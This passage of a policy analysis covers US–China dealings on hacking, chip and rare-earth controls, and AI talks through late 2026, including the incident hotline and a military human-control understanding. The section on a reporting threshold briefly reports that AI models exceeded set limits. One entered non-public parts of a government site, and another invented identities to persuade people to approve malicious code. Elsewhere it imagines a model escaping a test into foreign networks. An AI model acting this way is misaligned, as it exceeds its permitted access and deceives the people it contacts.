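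Obama's 2015 threat had a clear condition, and he could still carry it out after the summit. The 2018 tariffs were imposed over several complaints, so China could not have expected to remove them just by ending the hacking, and it had less reason to stop. By contrast, Breaking Defense's *China espionage cases not a bargaining chip in trade* (2019) reports that John Demers, who led the Justice Department's work on China, said that year that the department would not drop cases for a trade deal and would stop bringing them when the theft stopped. This is a better condition for enforcing a rule, but charges against people who stay in China are a weak penalty.

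### A rule about intent

The pledge forbade breaking into a company only when the intent was to help other companies, but the same stolen file can serve more than one purpose. FireEye cites navigation technology, which is useful to both armies and manufacturers. It says that nobody can confidently classify such a theft without seeing what happens to the data afterwards.

Rosenstein inferred the purpose of the hacking from its targets. Many of the companies that Chinese defendants had allegedly attacked were in industries that Beijing meant to develop under its "Made in China 2025" plan. That is reasonable evidence of a commercial motive, but a defence ministry would want secrets from some of the same industries. Trump's 2018 memorandum said the stolen information supported China's "military modernization" as well as its economic development, and the pledge did not cover spying for military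 purposes.

The two governments could have avoided the question of intent by banning all hacking of certain targets, such as private manufacturers. An accuser would then have needed to show only who broke in and on whose orders. But American agencies would have had to stay out of Chinese companies too, including those that supply China's armed forces, and Washington was unlikely to accept that.

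## Chip controls, rare earths and the trade truce

Trade allows the retaliation in kind that was missing from the hacking agreement, because Chinese AI companies need American chips and American factories need Chinese minerals. In 2025 each government cut off some of what the other needed, and then both agreed to pause for a year.

### Two chokepoints

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Chinese factories struggle to make chips as good, partly because the controls cover the machines they would need. A Chinese developer without these chips has to use weaker ones, buy from smugglers or rent time in a data centre abroad.

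Washington has widened the controls since then, though not steadily. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025 and that the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. But in April, Trump's officials had already banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The Cairo Review explains that the H20 was important for running finished models, so the ban threatened Chinese companies' services as well as their research.

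China's strongest economic weapon is its control of rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and factory machinery. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of certain rare earths. Carmakers cannot finish a car without these magnets, however little they cost, and new mines and refineries take years to build. The Cairo Review expected the first losses to come from stoppages at electric-car makers. In 2024, China had already barred exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

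On 30 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its controls to any company at least half owned by foreign companies on its restricted lists. Until then, a listed company could often buy what it wanted through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule closed that loophole, but it also cut off many companies that Washington had never accused of anything, and suppliers had to work out who owned their customers.

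China responded on 9 October with much wider controls. They covered more rare earths, some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Some also applied to goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, so a European manufacturer could have needed Beijing's permission to sell to an American customer. The United States had used the same method for years to stop foreign factories from selling chips to China.

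### What each side suspended

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. The terms below are the American account, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Export controls** | Suspended the affiliates rule for one year | Suspended the controls of 9 October and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
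| **Tariffs** | Cut one set of tariffs by 10 percentage points and kept the steepest ones suspended | Suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March |
| **Shipping** | Suspended measures against Chinese ships for one year | Withdrew its retaliation |
| **Other promises** | Extended some exemptions from older tariffs | Agreed to buy soybeans, lift measures against American companies and end investigations of American chip firms |

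The United States did not list the 2022 chip controls among its concessions. China did not repeal its April 2025 licensing system either, although the White House said that general licences would amount to the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls dating back to 2023. The truce mostly undid the two newest measures and left each government's main export controls in place.

Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, describes a broader pledge in DigiChina's May 2026 forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. He says the two leaders agreed at Busan that neither side would take any step the other saw as a major escalation, especially on chips or minerals. The White House's document contains no such pledge. Chinese officials could therefore see a new American chip control as a breach even if it complied with the published terms.

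Each government agreed to pause because the other could do serious damage within weeks, while replacing what the other supplied would take years. But each had only suspended its newest controls and could restore them at short notice. Both also used the pause to prepare for its end. On the same trip to Asia, Trump signed agreements on critical minerals with Malaysia and Thailand, while China continued building its own chip industry. These precautions were sensible, but they weakened the truce, because a country that no longer needs the other's exports has less to lose by resuming the trade conflict, and its rival can anticipate that change.

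A licence requirement also makes a breach hard to recognise. American officials have often complained that companies do not get enough rare earths from China, but from outside, a deliberate delay looks much like one caused by a backlog of applications. The United States could therefore mistake an ordinary delay for a breach and punish it, or tolerate a real breach.

### The H200 chips

During the truce, Washington loosened one of its chip controls, with little result. It licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest. Each company could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan, 2026).

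AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 to China. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If Stan's figures are right, those roughly 20,000 chips were less than 3 percent of what Washington had allowed.

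The Chinese companies wanted more, but their own government held them back. Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society, told DigiChina that China's leading AI companies want American chips for work that Chinese chips still cannot do well. Security officials in Beijing fear that buying American chips will deepen China's dependence and take customers away from its own chipmakers. In August, Beijing was admitting H200s case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

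### The truce comes due

The American and Chinese suspensions were due to end around 10 November 2026. On 23 September, the day before Xi's White House dinner, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a two-month extension to see whether the two sides could reach "a bigger deal". He also said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but too few other American farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026) reported no progress at the summit on tariffs, rare earths or chips.

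In October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would give Beijing something new to withhold or to offer in negotiations, but American companies depend much less on Chinese AI than on Chinese minerals.

On 6 November, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Vice Premier He Lifeng that China must immediately deliver the rare earths and make the farm purchases it had promised. The Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Both governments still renewed their suspensions three days later.

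China extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff, its mineral controls and its measures against 27 American companies until 10 January 2027 (The Express Tribune, *China extends US trade truce by two months*, 2026). The United States extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). It also extended its suspension of the shipping measures (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

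A week later, the US Commerce Department released a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over the internet. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units on the American government's scale of chip performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H200s would reach the threshold, about 1% of the 75,000 that Washington had licensed each company to buy. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until the middle of February, to get a licence.

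Domestic events partly explain the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal that had just led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also negotiating the truce.

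China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The published terms of the truce did not forbid the rule, so the claim of a breach depends on the wider understanding that Triolo describes.

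On 24 November, eight days after the rule appeared, China extended the suspension of its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January 2027 (People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). It did not retaliate with mineral controls that month. It may have wanted to protect the truce or save its response for the next negotiation. Either way, China showed more restraint than strict tit-for-tat would have produced, which kept one hostile step from ending the truce.

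### What was left for Miami

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were friendly, but that disputes over chips and export controls remained. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

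The next opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce was to expire. The two governments had proposed cutting tariffs on $60 billion of goods, half from each side, but had not settled the details. They also disagreed about rare-earth deliveries, farm purchases and, more recently, the remote-access rule. Meanwhile, American courts had struck down some of Trump's tariffs. His officials planned to replace them under a different law, and China said it would adjust its own tariffs depending on what the United States did.

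Farm goods looked like the easiest place to make progress. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought both sides might start with something simple to build trust. That could extend the truce by a few months without settling anything about chips.

### Whether chip controls buy safety rules

Some supporters of chip controls see them as a way to get China to accept rules on AI. Amodei made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay. He wanted democracies to gain a decisive lead, partly by limiting their adversaries' access to chips, until those adversaries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". His proposed bargain was broader than a safety agreement, but the same reasoning would apply to one, since a government that needs chips might accept inspections or limits to get them.

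The events of 2025 partly support him, because they show that export controls can win concessions. China suspended its October controls when the United States suspended the affiliates rule. But each government gave up only what it had just imposed, so both ended up roughly where they had been in September. Triolo calls this strategy of escalating to de-escalate "a dead end" that damages companies without creating stable leverage. That is a little harsh, since the truce stopped a costly fight, but neither country gained a concession on AI safety from it.

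Unlike Obama's threat of sanctions in 2015, the chip controls come with no clear condition for ending them. No American administration has publicly offered to lift them in return for a particular safety rule, so China has no reason to think that accepting one would bring it more chips.

The H200 episode raises a further doubt, because Beijing would hardly make a large concession to obtain chips that it was keeping out of its own market. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) suggests that China felt less urgency about relief from American controls as its own industry grew. Access to computing power outside China may be a better offer, because it lets Chinese companies use American chips without taking domestic sales from Chinese chipmakers. China's sharp response to the remote-access rule fits this idea, though angry statements are easy to make and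 do not show how much Beijing would give up.

### Whether they make safety rules impossible

Triolo argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that American policy "has blocked—and will continue to preclude" progress on international rules for AI safety. He reasons that no rules can work worldwide without China, and that China will not help write them while the United States is trying to hold back China's AI industry.

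He traces the controls partly to researchers who wanted to restrict computing power to prevent misuse by anyone, an idea Washington later used against China. He also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had unlimited computing power. When a company known for its concern about safety supports controls and cites a commercial rival's progress as a reason, Chinese officials can easily conclude that safety is an excuse.

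Some evidence suggests that they do think this way. Lee reports that Beijing first treated the powers of Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or as a pretext for denying China access. Chinese experts were similarly suspicious of Amodei's slowdown plan. But Lee also says that officials came to see Mythos as a danger once they considered what such a model could do to Chinese telecoms and infrastructure.

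The record of negotiations contradicts the claim that rules are impossible. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024, two years after the chip controls began. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI while the controls were still in force, and the American trade representative said afterwards that the controls had not come up. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Even Triolo describes a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its new AI safety organisation.

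These commitments required little sacrifice, however, and none of them limited what either country could build. A cap on training would make chips a direct issue, because China would be accepting a limit while the United States kept its advantage in hardware. Triolo's argument is much stronger for that kind of rule. Chip controls probably do little to prevent modest rules, but are a major obstacle to ambitious ones unless Washington is willing to make the controls part of the deal.

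In November 2026, Chinese ministries objected to the remote-access rule as economic coercion and an abuse of national security, without mentioning AI safety. The stated reason for the rule in the American press release was the need to protect sensitive technology, but the release also contained the term "super intelligence", which is in the name of the two governments' safety dialogue. The overlap is minor, but it will not help persuade Chinese officials that the rule and the dialogue are separate.

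### Economic weapons and shared dangers

The trade truce is unusually well suited to reciprocal enforcement. A company that loses its supply of magnets knows within weeks, and its government can respond by withholding something of similar value. Neither side can win outright before the other reacts. If the truce collapses, companies will lose money and factories may close, but the two governments can agree to another later.

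A rule against a shared danger is harder to enforce this way. Suppose both countries promise to test their AI models for help with biological weapons, and one secretly stops. The other may not find out until someone has used a model to cause harm. If it stops testing too, it endangers its own people along with everyone else's, so its threat to stop is not very believable. It would have to punish the breach by other means, perhaps chip controls or tariffs, and a trade dispute could then put the safety rule at risk.

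Such a rule also depends less on fear of punishment. China has little reason to keep supplying rare earths to American arms makers if the United States resumes its pressure, but it would still benefit from keeping terrorists away from dangerous models.

Bargaining over economic weapons can also reward a government for creating more of them. The affiliates rule was a month old when the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending controls that were three weeks old. Both governments learned that a new restriction can be useful mainly as a concession. That lesson would be dangerous if applied to AI, because a government might build a system it did not need just to trade it away.

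## US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden. By September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two officials who ran the trade truce, were also running the AI talks. They discussed AI in New York during a negotiation about tariffs and minerals. From May 2024 to November 2026, the only specific promise the governments made about their own use of AI that clearly appears in both their accounts was to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

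### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and how it governed AI at home.

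The meeting produced no joint statement, list of shared risks or date for another round. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate their restrictions on technology exports. The Chinese delegation complained about the restrictions at the meeting, and the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. China also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, a position it still held in 2026.

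The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office. But in 2024 they did support each other's nonbinding resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly, an American one on safe and trustworthy systems and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for caution in developing military AI. This was a political statement, without inspections or a plan for further talks.

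The Lima promise covers only the last step before a launch. Before that, computers process satellite warnings, estimate where missiles are heading and may suggest a response. If a president had a few minutes to act on a false warning from an AI system, the decision would still be a human one and would satisfy the promise. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States had promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to carrying out the president's decision and also in those critical to informing it, which the Lima wording leaves out.

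Neither side can check the other's compliance, because a government is very unlikely to show foreigners the software inside its nuclear command centre. The promise depends on neither leader wanting to give a machine the decision to use nuclear weapons. That makes it easy to keep, but weak evidence that the two countries would accept a rule they were tempted to break. The temptation could still arise here, because a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has some reason to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did in the 1980s.

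### Beijing, May 2026, and the Mythos model

The next summit commitment on AI came eighteen months later. By then Trump was president, and Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release to the public. Mythos gave each government a concrete reason to talk. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists would get such a model, while Chinese officials could see that American organisations already had one and China did not.

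At the Beijing summit, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI. The evidence is Bessent's remark about a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups and a brief confirmation of talks from China's Foreign Ministry. The White House fact sheet on the summit omits AI, so there is no official American text to compare with a Chinese one. Bessent did not specify which models the protocol would cover or who would enforce it.

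Such a protocol would be awkward for China, whose companies publish models that anyone can download. But open models can also help with defense. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his staff first tried to defend against the attack by OpenAI's agents with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hackers can download the same model, so Bessent's worry remains.

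### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent, He and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met in New York on Sunday 20 September. China Daily's short report on trade, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its last sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

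Diplomats and security officials held the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators have since taken over. This has some advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But neither man commands soldiers or runs an institute that tests AI models. China has also cut off other channels to show displeasure, and a dispute over magnets or chips could now interrupt the AI talks as well.

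Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account late on Friday, and China published its own on Saturday. The American wording below comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the White House, and the Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

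| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Status of the talks** | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
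| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two texts use different names for the technology but otherwise match so closely that negotiators must have agreed on the wording. Both refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that the New York conversation was an earlier one. Both also describe the incident channel as not yet set up.

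The two governments differ on whether they agreed to rename AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Trump dislikes the older term, and Chinese officials may just have let him keep his own. The different names could still cause trouble in the incident channel. If an ordinary targeting program on a drone malfunctions, Chinese officials would probably call it an AI incident, but the Americans could decide that the program was not advanced enough to count as super intelligence.

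China listed AI seventh of the eight items in its text, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. Neither text names an activity that either country will stop or limit. As a guardrail, the September agreement is a rule on exchanging information, though most of its terms were still missing.

### Different plans for the dialogue

In the weeks after the summit, both governments explained what they wanted from the talks. On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. He called the dialogue part of the new relationship of strategic stability but repeated that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further on 23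 October, telling two American visitors that the countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" as well as guard against risks, as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported.

Bessent's plan was narrower and more practical. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

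Comparing test methods would be a real step beyond September, if China wants it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the American side's expected agenda included testing and human authority over decisions, while China's public summary listed neither. Bessent may have known that Chinese officials had agreed in private, or he may have been describing American hopes.

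Both countries were also recruiting partners. By mid-November, the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI. A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the declaration would affect the summit. Spokesperson Mao Ning did not answer directly, but said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian News.

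### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese government's account, published by its embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi's one sentence on AI said the two countries should communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same account, Trump listed farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as fields for more cooperation. The Korea Times reported that Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good.

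A day later, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

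The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this agreement, but it does not contradict Bessent, since Xi's general sentence about human control could cover military decisions. In Lima, by contrast, both governments put the nuclear commitment in writing. Bessent cited no document, and by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is therefore best treated as an American description of a conversation. China could later say that Xi never accepted a military rule, and Washington would have no published Chinese statement that he had.

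The officials listed as present in the Chinese account were in charge of party affairs, foreign policy, the economy and Guangdong province, and none of them runs the armed forces. Xi himself heads the military, so he could turn such a promise into orders, but outsiders would not necessarily know whether he had.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. The two governments had not announced a separate date for it by 17 November. Bessent and He were both in Shenzhen two days later, and they may have counted a conversation there, or the presidents' exchange, as the promised round. But neither the Chinese account of the summit nor Bessent's reported comments afterwards mentioned such a session. A separate working meeting on testing methods would have been more useful than a few minutes between the two presidents.

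### What "major military actions" could mean

Bessent first described a broad rule, that a person takes part in every military decision AI makes. He also described a narrower one, that AI may not act alone in "major" military actions, which implies that it may in minor ones. Later in the interview he gave a third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He probably meant the narrower rule each time, because the broad one would forbid weapons that armed forces already use, such as guns on some warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically when the crew has no time to approve each shot.

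He gave no definition of "major", and the narrower rule changes little without one. Generals do not start invasions without any person being involved. The harder cases are smaller and faster:

- A swarm of drones sinks a patrol boat after software mistakes it for a target.
- An AI agent defending a military network follows an intruder back to its source and disables a power station.
- A commander approves a plan in the morning, and software chooses several hundred targets during the day.

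The drone attack began small but could start a war. In the network case, the commander might not have known that the defence could cross a border. The morning's approval would count as "a human being involved" on almost any reading, even if nobody looked at a single target.

Both governments had left themselves similar leeway before. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person must approve each strike. China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in 2018, but its very narrow definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. If the Shenzhen understanding rests on these older positions, neither military would have to change much.

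An honest definition would also be difficult to enforce. From outside, a strike that a person approved looks the same as one that software chose. The attacked country could ask for records, but the attacker could prove its case only by revealing how its targeting works, so transparency would again conflict with security. The rule may still be worth having inside each army, because officers who want to keep a person in charge could point to their president's promise, provided that he had published it.

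### What the incident channel lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks. In November the two governments were still setting it up, and EconoTimes found nothing in their public statements about which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Berkowitz had noted in September that it was also unclear what sort of notice each side would give.

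Christopher LaRoche discusses the problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, using Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. Either government could then mistake a technical failure for an attack.

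#### A threshold for reporting

Recent incidents show how hard it would be to draw the line. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in internal training and evaluation got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. In another case, which became public in August, an Anthropic model in a British security test invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither incident harmed China, but in both an American model acted outside the limits people had set, and Chinese officials would surely like to know how.

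A rule requiring warnings only after damage in the other country would not cover either incident. Extending it to any loss of control would cover both, but would also produce so many warnings about trivial incidents that officials would soon stop reading them carefully. The broader rule would also require each government to admit weaknesses in its leading companies' products.

If the governments let officials judge which incidents to report, the officials will probably report too few. Suppose an official puts the harm from a misread incident at 100 and the embarrassment of reporting one at 5. Reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of a misreading is above 5 percent, and for most incidents the chance will seem lower. The official is also likely to underestimate that chance, because people who know that something was an accident find it hard to imagine how it looks to a suspicious rival.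 An agreed list of events to report would take this decision away from officials.

Governments must also learn of an incident before they can report it. Most of the relevant systems belong to companies, and a company may need days to work out what its model did. A channel between the two governments would therefore need each to require its companies to report incidents to it quickly. The September texts do not mention such a requirement.

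#### Staff and a response

The US Treasury negotiated the channel, but the government institute that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Pentagon would have to judge whether an intrusion was an attack. China has a similar choice between its commerce ministry, foreign ministry, internet regulator and army. The choice of agency affects what the channel can do, because a trade official can pass on a message at once but may not understand it, and an engineer who understands it could not tell an army to wait.

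An agreed response matters most in the hours after the alert. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and enters a Chinese telephone network, and US officials call their Chinese counterparts to warn them. Chinese engineers can see an intrusion from American servers. They have to decide whether to believe the call and whether to tell the Americans what they are seeing, which would reveal how well they can monitor their own network. They might want the model's technical details to help them block it, but Anthropic or OpenAI might refuse to give these to a competitor's government. If US officials say nothing for six hours because they have learned nothing new, Chinese officials could take the silence to mean that the call was a trick.

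Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested first sharing limited technical information that is not sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

### Trump against regulation, Xi for human control

Trump's public statements in September suggested that he was unlikely to agree on guardrails. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting Xi, he wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was also China's position. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, referring to the Department of Justice. He had also dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

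Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy do not fully match. They conflict less than they first appear to, because although Trump rejects robust regulation, his government can use a telephone line to warn China about accidents without telling any American company to slow down. A duty to report incidents or to test models before release would be harder to reconcile with his position, since it would be regulation of the kind he says he opposes. His remark in Shenzhen that guardrails are good moved him closer to his Treasury secretary, but it did not commit him to any specific measure.

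Standing beside Trump a few hours after the post, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He did not confirm that China wanted to leave everything as it was. Roytburg notes that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before. One of them, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, spoke of AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Xi did not mention demonstrating control. A government can say its AI is under human control until something visibly goes wrong, and rivals cannot test the claim.

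China has put more visible effort into an institution of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and prevent a few American companies from dominating the technology. This appeals to governments that cannot build frontier models and worry about losing access to them. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The remark was aimed at American chip controls, but it would apply equally to a safety agreement that kept the strongest models in two countries.

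The organisation's main appeal is access to AI, which can conflict with Xi's call for human control when the thing being spread is a powerful open model. The two aims are compatible for most of what developing countries want, such as translation or crop forecasts. Xi's call probably reflects a real preference about AI inside China, since a party that censors the internet is unlikely to welcome AI systems that nobody commands. It is much weaker evidence of which limits he would accept on Chinese laboratories or the Chinese army in exchange for American ones.

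The two leaders' positions are thus closer in practice than in tone. Trump opposes AI rules in general and Xi favours them, preferably at the UN, but so far both have approved the same small rule.

### Whether the talks are worth having

None of these steps has required either government to give up anything, and a sceptic will see little reason to expect more. Leaders repeat reassuring statements because doing so requires no concessions. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) gives the example of the five permanent members of the Security Council, whose leaders declared on 3 January 2022 that a nuclear war must never be fought. Fifty-two days later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

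Talks can also serve other purposes. For Trump, a summit is an achievement in itself. Xi can appear as the responsible leader while asking for looser chip controls, one of his main requests in September. Lewis's warning that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States is not much of a concern so far, because nothing agreed to date slows either country. The warning would apply if Washington held back a domestic decision to protect the dialogue.

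The more serious worry is that talks could mislead. If American officers believe that China has promised to keep a person involved in every decision, they may assume that a Chinese drone attack was deliberate when a malfunction caused it. A government that hacks its rival could also use the incident channel to blame the attack on an escaped AI model.

How much this weakens the channel depends on how often governments lie. Suppose Beijing thinks that 20 percent of serious intrusions by American AI are accidents and the rest are deliberate, and that Washington reports every accident. If Washington also passes off one in ten deliberate intrusions as an accident, a report should raise Beijing's estimate that an intrusion was accidental from 20 percent to about 71 percent. If Washington lies about half of them, the estimate should rise only to about 33 percent. The channel can therefore survive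 some abuse, but a government that uses it as cover will soon find that nobody believes its true reports. Failing to report an accident is also risky, because once Beijing expects to hear about every accident, it will take an unreported one for an attack, even if Washington had not yet discovered it.

Supporters of the talks reply that earlier crisis agreements began just as modestly. Washington and Moscow did not agree on which events required a warning until eight years after they opened their hotline. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, with permanent staff to exchange notices. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, took a similar view of the September summit. He said in an Associated Press report that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more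 lasting than a friendship between two leaders.

The precedents show that a weak beginning is no reason to give up, but they cannot show that weak beginnings usually lead to something better, because people remember the hotline and forget talks that went nowhere, such as the 2024 Geneva meeting. Progress at sea was also discouragingly slow. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters there 16 years after they set up regular talks, whereas the AI models that worried both governments in 2026 had not existed a year or two earlier.

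Still, the sceptics have a stronger case against relying on the talks than against holding them. A working hotline would cost almost nothing, and it could matter a great deal if an American or Chinese model got loose in the other country's networks. Washington and Beijing could have settled the first practical questions, such as who would answer and what the hotline would be for, without giving away any technology. Two months after the Washington summit, they had not publicly said that they had done so.

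## Proposals for exchanging warnings and keeping parallel rules

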